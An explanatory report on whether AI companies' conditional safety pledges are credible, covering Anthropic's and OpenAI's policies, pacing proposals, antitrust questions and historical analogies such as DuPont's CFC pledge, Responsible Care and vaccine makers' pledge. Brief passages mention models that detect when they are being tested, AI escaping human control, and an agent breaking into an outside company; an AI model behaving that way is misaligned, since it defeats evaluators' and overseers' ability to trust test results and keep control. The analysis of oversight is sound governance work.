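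Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the pledge on 24 February 2026. It lists both what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For AI that could automate the work of large research teams, for example, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all its critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the findings, but does not commit to making that argument.

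In a post on the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was too much to call them safe and too little to prove them dangerous.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

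In the policy, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Two of the three reasons in the post have little to do with competitors. Under the 2023 policy, a company that did not know how to secure a model was supposed to pause until it did, and Anthropic had warned then that complying might take research breakthroughs. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than weakening it this way. But Anthropic withdrew this one before reaching the levels at which it expected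 compliance to become very hard, so outsiders never learned whether it would have kept the promise at that point. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the old policy had presented some of the new recommendations as unilateral commitments.

The policy keeps a reduced promise to delay in an appendix. The promise applies to "highly capable" models, which the policy roughly defines as those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in one year.

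| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford to copy | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
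| Competitors are close behind, and at least one is careless | Nothing about delay |

The last row is missing from the appendix, but it probably describes the industry in autumn 2026. Amodei said that American frontier companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and xAI had received an F for safety in July. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. It therefore seems unlikely to have to delay under these promises, and seems to have little to lose, on average, by making them. The appendix was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

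### OpenAI's clauses about rivals

By default, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies its requirements whether or not competitors do the same. It lets OpenAI loosen them in response to a careless rival, but OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

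Under this clause, OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place until a rival's carelessness gives it a reason to loosen them. Anthropic promises to delay only if its rivals are careful or far behind. OpenAI's default is easier for outsiders to monitor, because the company has to announce when it uses the exception. Anthropic can carry on without announcing anything, although it has said that its regular risk reports will describe gaps between its own safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. Both policies let the least careful competitor influence how careful everybody else is. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether loosening its safeguards added to the risk.

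OpenAI made an older and more generous promise in its 2018 Charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

This promise would address the race directly, because a leader whose nearest rival had joined it would have less reason to hurry. It would apply when OpenAI was behind, and a company that expects to lose a race gives up less by leaving it. Keeping the promise would still be an enormous sacrifice for a company with investors and customers to satisfy. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, cares enough about safety and is close enough to success, so it could go on competing with Anthropic for years without clearly breaking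 its word.

### Asking for the means to slow down together

In June 2026, Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. It also proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development. Scientific American reported that the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed, but found the proposal short on specifics. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software developer's blog Tech Trenches, calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival will always refuse.

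That criticism is strongest if nobody tries to make the condition easier to meet. In late July, employees of the frontier companies asked for help with this in a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

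By 28 July, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, according to one count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn. Almost nobody from xAI seems to have signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies, though OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

The companies and their employees gave up very little by endorsing the letter. But a company that secretly hoped never to stop would have a reason to oppose tools for verifying that its rivals had slowed, because those tools would make it more likely that it would have to keep its conditional promise. Support for verification is therefore slightly better evidence of sincerity than the promise itself, and it will become much better evidence if the companies open their own training runs to inspection.

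Amodei's September essay set out three steps. Anthropic took the first on its own by promising to admit embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. In the third, those governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Amodei said the steps did not have to happen strictly in order. He preferred regulation to voluntary agreement because it would also cover companies that refused to cooperate, according to a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

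In November, Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that the law would require of everyone, but Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. Anthropic is prepared to accept the other 46 to 76 days only if its rivals must accept them too. Amodei said that the company might lengthen its own wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

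Even the longer wait may gain little time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The 126-day delay is far shorter than the 360 days that Häggström's simpler assumptions would give, because researchers in the model keep working with the best system already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In September Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year. The estimate depends on a speculative model, but it suggests that a law based on his proposal would fall well short of his aim.

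### Whether companies need permission

American competition law may forbid rival AI companies from agreeing to slow development. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions, such as one for joint research, give only partial protection.

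The first payoff table shows why such agreements are legally suspect. Even companies that see no danger would each prefer stopping together, with a payoff of 3, to racing, with a payoff of 1. They would save on computing power and could keep selling their current models without fear of a better one. So wanting a joint slowdown is no evidence that a company fears a catastrophe, since companies that don't fear one would want it too.

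Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver. He said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been working together on safety for several weeks.

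The two companies may have been talking about different things. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, and several current and former officials think this approach could cover work on AI safety. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Lehane was referring to conversations about safety, which are probably already legal, while the legality of a joint limit on pace is in doubt. According to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026), by October the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

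They could also have asked the Justice Department to review a specific agreement under its procedure for proposed business arrangements. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. Outsiders could learn much more from a proposed agreement with dates and limits than from a general request for an exemption.

In a post on 13 September, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), David Sacks argued that laboratories need nobody's permission to slow down. He said Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and a growing lead, so they had no need to restrain competitors who were not even close. He also said that after the Hugging Face attack it was good business to trade some power for reliability, because customers wanted predictable models and a damaging cyberattack could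 bring huge liability. If the companies demanded their preferred regulations as a condition of slowing down, he said, it would look like blackmail.

Sacks is right that no company needs a waiver to slow down alone, as Anthropic's delay in November showed. His advice that the two companies "agree not to build" superintelligence is less clear, because the law might forbid such an agreement. His argument also depends on the size of their lead. If the next company is three months behind, the leaders can stop for three months before it catches up, and after that their pause no longer slows progress at the frontier. By November Google and Moonshot AI had models close to the best on some measures, so a pause by the two leaders could probably have delayed that progress by only a few months.

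That is still more than the companies offered. The race argument gives a leading company a reason not to take a years-long pause, but it hardly explains why the company can't pause until its competitors catch up. In its appendix, Anthropic accepts this in principle by promising to delay while it is far enough ahead. But OpenAI is near the front, and that is enough to keep the promise from applying.

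A global condition is even less likely to be met. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two governments have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which might help them verify a later agreement but does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

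### When voluntary commitments work

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study when promises between rivals make a race safer. Two teams compete for a large prize. A careful team spends resources on precautions and moves at speed 1, while a careless team skips them and moves at a higher speed, *s*. If a careless team wins, it has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster that wipes out its gains.

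Two careful teams share the prize, while two careless teams share it *s* times sooner but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. When the prize is much larger than any other income, two careless teams do better than two careful ones if *s*(1 − *p*) is more than 1. A careless team wins the whole prize against a careful one, so carelessness is tempting even at higher levels of risk. A team that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless does better by being careful only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1.

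If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, these formulas give three ranges:

| Chance of disaster | What happens without promises or penalties | What would be best for both teams |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Teams take risks | Taking risks |
| 33% to 78% | Teams mostly take risks | Being careful |
| Above 78% | Teams are careful | Being careful |

Han and colleagues then let teams promise to be careful, with the promise taking effect only if both teams agreed. They simulated a population of 100 teams that tended to copy whichever strategies did best. Some teams refused to promise, some promised and cheated, and some kept their promises and punished cheats. Punishment slowed both the cheat and the team that punished it.

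In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful teams were careful with teams that made the same promise, careless with those that did not, and punished those that broke it. As a result, careless behaviour was less common than when teams could punish but not make promises. Where the risk was low, teams that openly refused to promise did best, which was also the better outcome in the model. Punishing every careless team at low risk, whether or not it had promised anything, suppressed useful risk-taking. When punishment did little harm to its target compared with how much it harmed the punisher, some teams that broke their promises survived. Penalties from an outside institution had similar effects to penalties from rivals.

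The model's results are more favorable to conditional promises than their critics are, because the successful strategy in the middle range was to be careful only with partners who had promised the same. But that strategy also included punishment, and teams in the model could see immediately who had cheated, whereas AI companies often can't see what their rivals are training. The model also leaves out the main feature of a catastrophe, harm to others, because a careless team's disaster destroys only its own gains. If the disaster also harmed the careful team, caution would be best for both teams over a wider range of risks, but each would still be tempted to cut corners.

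Neither Anthropic's appendix nor OpenAI's Charter sets a penalty for breaking its promise. Han and colleagues suggest that a company that broke its promise could lose its public reputation, but this penalty looks weak given how many AI companies have moved their safety thresholds. Rivals could threaten a stronger penalty, such as persuading chipmakers or cloud providers to stop supplying the company. Competition law might treat that as an illegal boycott, so an effective penalty would probably have to come from a government.

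## Safety pledges in the chemical and drug industries

Chemical and drug companies have also made public promises about products that could do great harm. Some of these promises are old enough that historians know what came of them.

### DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable, nontoxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine would destroy ozone, the gas that blocks the sun's most harmful ultraviolet rays. Because the reaction does not use up the chlorine, a single atom could destroy many ozone molecules.

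DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, with over half of American capacity, promised to stop making them if the theory that they deplete ozone proved right. *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (2019), a business history, dates the promise to 1974. DuPont repeated it in a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975, saying that if "reputable evidence" showed that some of these chemicals endangered health by depleting ozone, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". A Greenpeace paper, *Du Pont*, quotes the advertisement. DuPont gave Congress a similar assurance, according to Smith (1998), a study of the ethics of its strategy.

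DuPont's promise comes closer than any other case to what critics now ask of AI companies, because DuPont named a product it was already selling and a condition under which it would stop. But the promise did not include a timetable, an outside judge or an estimate of the lost revenue, which are three of the six parts of a complete renunciation.

DuPont then worked to keep CFCs on sale. It helped pay for academic research on the theory and asked politicians to wait two or three years for the results (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). A company spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans. Customers didn't wait for the results. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, gave up CFCs in its aerosols, and other firms followed. The US government banned most aerosol uses in 1978. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)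 proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped found a lobbying group to oppose them.

DuPont had some scientific support for its resistance. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences estimated the likely loss of ozone at 2% to 4%, well below earlier estimates of 10% to 15%. But DuPont also stopped the research that would have made its promise easier to keep. It had been spending $3 million to $4 million a year to develop substitutes, and in the early 1980s it spent nothing. A company that thought it might have to stop selling CFCs had good reason to keep working on a replacement.

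In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following June, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the effect of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In a position statement that September, DuPont said that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, but that it would be prudent to limit them worldwide. It added that substitutes could be available in volume in about five years if somebody provided the incentives. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty, though it still argued that the science did not justify an immediate cut.

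Several senators then asked Du Pont to keep its promise. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* gives most of the dates.

| Date in 1988 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 February | Three senators challenge DuPont to honour its pledge from the 1970s |
| 4 March | DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, repeats the pledge but refuses to act on it |
| 15 March | A panel of scientists assembled by NASA reports ozone losses well beyond Antarctica |
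| 24 March | DuPont announces that it will phase out CFCs completely, but gives no date |

In his refusal, Heckert wrote that there was "no available measure of the contribution of CFCs to any observed ozone change". This was hard to defend, because in autumn 1987 research aircraft over Antarctica had detected chlorine monoxide, strong evidence that chlorine compounds were destroying the ozone there. The NASA panel added a measured ozone loss of 1.7% to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere, where most people live. McFarland was the panel's only industry member. Within a week of its report, DuPont's senior managers accepted his and Steed's advice to end CFC production.

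DuPont took years to end CFC production. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Joseph Glas, who ran the CFC division, set a goal of finishing by the turn of the century. In January 1990 the company testified that finishing by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects industry warnings about regulation. Less than two years later, DuPont moved its target to 1996 after new findings that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). By the mid-1990s DuPont had cut production for sale by 75% from the 1986 level, and said it was making the rest because governments and customers still needed it.

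### Why DuPont changed its mind

The new science best explains the timing. DuPont refused on 4 March and agreed on 24 March, and the main change in between was the panel's report. The Senate had also recently approved the Montreal Protocol, but DuPont had backed the treaty for months.

DuPont's commercial interests explain why it was ready to act on the science. CFCs brought in $600 million a year, only about 2% of its sales. In the early 1980s the business made an after-tax profit of about 3%, which would be $18 million on sales of that size. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them. If a substitute at five times the price replaced only half the volume, sales would rise from $600 million to $1.5 billion.

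Customers would not pay that much while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed rules that also bound its competitors. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that this was one of the main reasons it sought an international treaty, and that the 1988 announcement only sped up a change that began in 1986. Patent expiry, a popular alternative explanation, can't account for the switch, because Smith dates the expiry to the 1940s, 40 years before DuPont changed its policy.

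A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the decision's financial effects in the week it was made. That could be true, because managers had understood since 1986 that they could profit from substitutes. But they did discuss publicity. The vice-president for external affairs warned that a competitor might announce first, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the credit.

DuPont's plan carried risks. Chemical companies in Japan and elsewhere were developing substitutes for the same $2.7 billion market, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry." Electronics firms switched to cleaning methods that needed no CFC-like chemical. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

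The pledge seems to have mattered less than the science or the money. For 12 days in February and March 1988, the senators had little except the pledge to persuade DuPont, and Heckert turned them down. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports that people generally saw the senators' letter as an embarrassment for the company. DuPont denied that the letter had influenced it, but when its officials visited several senators to explain the new policy, they left out Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter. The pledge may have made it harder for the company to dispute the panel's findings, and so brought the announcement forward by weeks or months.

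The pledge may also have delayed action in earlier years. Smith argues that it gave DuPont credibility and slowed the move towards a ban. DuPont alone decided what counted as reputable evidence, so it could make the promise in 1975 without giving up any sales. Smith proposes that companies publish objective standards of proof and stop production if the evidence meets them. DuPont could have promised, for example, to end production within five years if an international panel measured an ozone loss of more than 1% over populated areas.

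AI companies could follow that advice, and a named product would give legislators something to hold them to, as it did in 1988. But government and university scientists could measure ozone without DuPont's help. There is no agreed measure of how close an AI model is to escaping human control, and the companies hold most of the relevant test results. DuPont also faced a regulator that had already banned some uses of its product, and a treaty that restrained its competitors. The European Union has banned some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but no treaty limits how capable companies may make their models.

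An AI company would have to give up much more than DuPont did. CFCs made up 2% of DuPont's sales, and it had a more profitable product to sell instead, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on more capable models for most of their expected growth. DuPont could also wait for evidence of damage and still stop in time to limit it, because the ozone layer had thinned by only a few percent in two decades. An AI company that promised to stop once somebody proved its models could cause a catastrophe might not get that proof until the catastrophe happened.

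Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that regulators can look for alliances of "the green and the greedy", because some companies gain more than others from any new rule. An AI company with the best tools for monitoring its models might support a law requiring them. The company's motives would be as mixed as DuPont's, but the law could still make AI safer.

### The chemical industry's code after Bhopal

The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* contrasts DuPont, which came to want rules that raised its rivals' costs, with the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which was trying to prevent new rules altogether. In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish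 between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the conduct of careless ones. According to Nash, who compared several environmental codes, trade associations tend to adopt them in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

In October 1989 the association created Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the codes specified procedures but not results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider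 had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for failing to follow the codes.

Scholars disagreed about whether such a code could work. Companies might improve because their peers shamed them, managers absorbed new values or members shared useful methods. But a careless company might join to improve its reputation and then make less effort, since outsiders would find it harder to tell members apart.

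King and Lenox tested these predictions using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 American chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. US law required plants above a certain size to report their toxic chemical releases to the EPA, whether or not they belonged to the programme. King and Lenox weighted 246 of these chemicals by how dangerous they were, using the EPA's thresholds for reporting a spill. The threshold was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

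They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry. A plant that released more than expected scored badly, even if its total was small. They used these scores to test whether members improved faster from year to year than non-members. They also ran a version of the test that adjusts for lasting differences between companies.

They found no evidence that Responsible Care had made its members improve faster. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that members had improved significantly more slowly than the rest of the industry (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). The companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more than expected for their size and type of business. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure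 and greater efficiency.

This comparison could understate what the programme did. Members had to help suppliers and customers improve their practices, so some of the benefit may have gone to non-members. The study also measured only pollution, while the codes covered accidents and emergencies too. But *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) also found no sign of a benefit. It covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, and allowed for the possibility that companies that chose to join would have polluted differently anyway. In 2002 the industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes and introduced a security programme with third-party verification.

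AI companies' safety frameworks resemble Responsible Care in that they mostly describe procedures and the companies largely judge their own compliance. Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest on the White House commitments, but someone would have to score members and non-members every year on the same measure, as King and Lenox did, to find out whether membership helped.

They could do that because the law made almost the whole industry report the same figures, and because the EPA had already ranked the chemicals by danger. AI has no such ranking, so nobody has settled how many successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards are as bad as one agent that breaks into an outside company. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report serious incidents, which is a start, but these may be too rare to reveal much about a company's performance. King and Lenox chose not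 to measure accidents for that reason. Reports of smaller, more frequent failures would make a better measure.

### The vaccine makers' pledge

In the summer of 2020 President Trump suggested that a covid-19 vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November. Many Americans feared that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would give in to political pressure and authorise one too early. On 8 September the chief executives of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi made a joint pledge. Each company would apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after a phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing, had shown that its vaccine was safe and effective. The trial also had to meet the requirements of expert regulators such as the FDA.

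The first American applications met that condition. Pfizer and BioNTech applied on 20 November, after a trial with about 44,000 participants. Of the 170 participants who had caught covid-19, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine. Moderna applied ten days later with results from a trial of about 30,000. Russia had approved the Sputnik V vaccine in August, before a phase 3 trial, but the vaccine's developer had not signed the pledge.

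The companies probably gave up little by keeping the pledge. The FDA had already said in June that it expected a vaccine to be at least 50% effective in a large trial, and in October it asked for about two months of safety data after the final dose. A company that applied without this evidence could expect a refusal, so even an unscrupulous company had reason to wait.

The pledge could still have been useful if the FDA had given in to pressure from the White House, because the agency can't authorise a vaccine early if no company applies. The leading Western developers all made the same promise, so each could wait without much fear that another would get ahead by skipping the trial. Outsiders could easily check whether a company had kept its word, because regulators and the press would know when it applied and what its trial had found.

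AI companies could make a similar joint promise not to release a model until it had passed a specified set of tests. But the vaccine makers could promise to meet the FDA's requirements because the FDA had written some, and no company could legally sell a vaccine in the United States without its permission. AI companies that promised adequate testing would each have to decide for themselves what was adequate. The vaccine trials could also measure success simply, by comparing the number of infections in two randomly chosen groups. Nobody can test for a catastrophe this way, because there is only one world and so no control group. A promise about release also wouldn't cover a model's use inside the company, where it might do harm before anyone outside knew about it.

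### Registering trials before the results are known

A drug trial can measure many things, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and days in hospital. If a drug does nothing, and each of ten independent measures has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, the chance that at least one will show a benefit is about 40%. Researchers who choose what to emphasise after seeing the results can present that lucky finding as the purpose of the trial.

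Registration makes this harder, because researchers must publicly record the main outcome before the trial begins. The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. A 2007 federal law required researchers to register most drug trials after the earliest stage and to report the results of many of them.

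*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compares trial results from before and after the register opened. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency.

| When the trial was published | Trials | Significant benefit on the main outcome | Share |
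|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 17 | 57% |
| 2000 or later | 25 | 2 | 8% |

One would expect this large drop if researchers had previously been choosing their best results. Kaplan and Irvin also checked other explanations. The share of placebo-controlled trials had not changed, and industry-funded trials were no more likely to report a benefit.

Still, the study compared two periods and was not an experiment, so it can't separate the effect of registration from other changes. Doctors were treating heart disease better by 2000, which left new treatments less room to improve on existing care. Researchers may already have tested the most promising ideas, and standards for running trials rose at about the same time. The study also covers only 55 government-funded trials, and registration might have more or less effect on trials that a drug company runs on its own product.

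An AI company could register its safety tests in much the same way. Before testing a new model, it would list the tests it planned to run, the number of attempts and the score it would treat as dangerous, and either publish the list or deposit it with an outside body. It could not then drop a test that went badly or change a threshold after seeing the result.

The number of test runs would matter a great deal, because an AI company usually hopes to find no misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 100, a company that runs it 50 times has about a 61% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. A company could therefore make a model look safe by testing it too little, even if it registered every test.

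AI developers also have more opportunity than drug researchers to get round registration. A drug researcher can't find out how patients will respond before enrolling them, but a developer can run a test privately, adjust the model until it passes and only then register the test. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. An outside body could limit both problems by choosing some of the tests and keeping them secret until the model was finished.

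Medical journals could enforce trial registration because researchers needed them to publish their work. AI companies publish their own system cards, so no outside publisher can reject the results of a test the company failed to register.

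## Binding commitments in nuclear power, banking and mining

Nuclear operators, banks and mining companies depend on outsiders, much as medical researchers depend on journals. These outsiders control the companies' insurance, licences or money, and can use that control when a company breaks a commitment.

### What makes a commitment binding

A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. It may remove an option, as when a company destroys the only copy of a model it has promised not to use. It may impose a penalty, as when a company deposits money that it will lose if it breaks its word. Or it may give the decision to someone else, such as a regulator who must approve each large training run.

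If the commitment device is strong enough, outsiders don't need to know whether the company is sincere, because the company will keep its promise even if its leaders never meant it or have since changed their minds.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rival governments that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They distinguish costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which make the feared act extremely difficult or impossible. The paper is about states, which have no court above them, whereas a company can sign a contract that a court will enforce. But the paper's four kinds of costly signal apply to companies too. In the table, a company would gain $2 billion by breaking a promise.

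| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Example | Does it deter the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Spends $3 billion on a safety laboratory | No |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Must pay $3 billion over ten years to run the laboratory | No |
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks the promise | Signs a contract with a $3 billion penalty | Yes, if someone detects the breach and enforces the contract |
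| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | Puts $3 billion in escrow, where an independent third party holds it | Yes, if the holder learns of the breach and keeps the money |

A company that has already spent $3 billion on a laboratory still gains $2 billion by breaking the promise. Its spending may be evidence of what it believes, but Patell and Guest think that between rival states, spending doesn't show even that. An aggressive state gains at least as much as a peaceful one from calming its rivals, so it will spend the same amount and wait.

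They also describe two ways a penalty can stop being effective. In the "power shift problem", a sum that looks large today becomes trivial once AI has made its owner much richer. A $3 billion penalty is about two weeks of sales at Anthropic's October run rate, but if sales grew tenfold, it would be little more than a day of sales. In the "type shift problem", intentions change because new people take charge or because power changes the people who have it. An AI company's board and chief executive can change in either of these ways.

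Foreclosure guarantees would avoid both problems, but they are hard to verify. Rivals would need to know that every AI system they knew of lacked either the ability or the tendency to do what they feared, and that there were no secret systems. If AI helped build its successors, the guarantee would have to cover those too. A company that deleted a dangerous model would face similar doubts, because it might have kept a copy or be able to train another.

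### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failed and operators misread what was happening. Later that year, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect their plants. INPO sends teams, which include staff from other utilities, to watch operators at work, examine records and interview managers. It then grades the plant and presents its findings to the company's chief executive. In the 1980s the grades ran from 1, the best, to 5.

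The grades matter partly because of insurance. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants. By 1984 NEIL required at least one utility, Philadelphia Electric, to let it see every INPO evaluation of its reactors, according to correspondence the utility's president sent to the government (Austin, 1988). Good grades can also lower a plant's premium. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry more than $1 billion of property insurance, so a company that refused inspection could lose cover it legally needs.

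The utilities had strong reasons to care about each other's conduct. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, stopped granting operating licences for months and demanded expensive changes at plants whose operators had done nothing wrong. The owners of a mutual insurer also pay for each other's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner must contribute if an accident costs the public more than the plant's own liability insurance covers. The maximum contribution is currently more than $150 million per reactor. Most utilities were regional monopolies, so they could help a neighbour run its plant better without losing customers to it.

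### The shutdown of Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested this system. Most of the dates come from a 12-page letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, which Austin forwarded to the NRC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds clear evidence of declining performance |
| December 1985 | INPO gives the plant its lowest grade, 5 |
| October 1986 | INPO raises the grade to 4 |
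| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | INPO lowers the grade to 5 again |
| January 1988 | Pate writes to the company's board |

INPO repeatedly warned Philadelphia Electric's chief executive, James Everett. Its 1985 evaluation listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety. In January 1986 Pate wrote to Everett that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". That April he met Everett and Austin privately after operators mishandled a control rod, which helps regulate the nuclear reaction. The company reorganised and announced improvement programmes, but INPO could not close the plant, and the underlying problems persisted despite its warnings.

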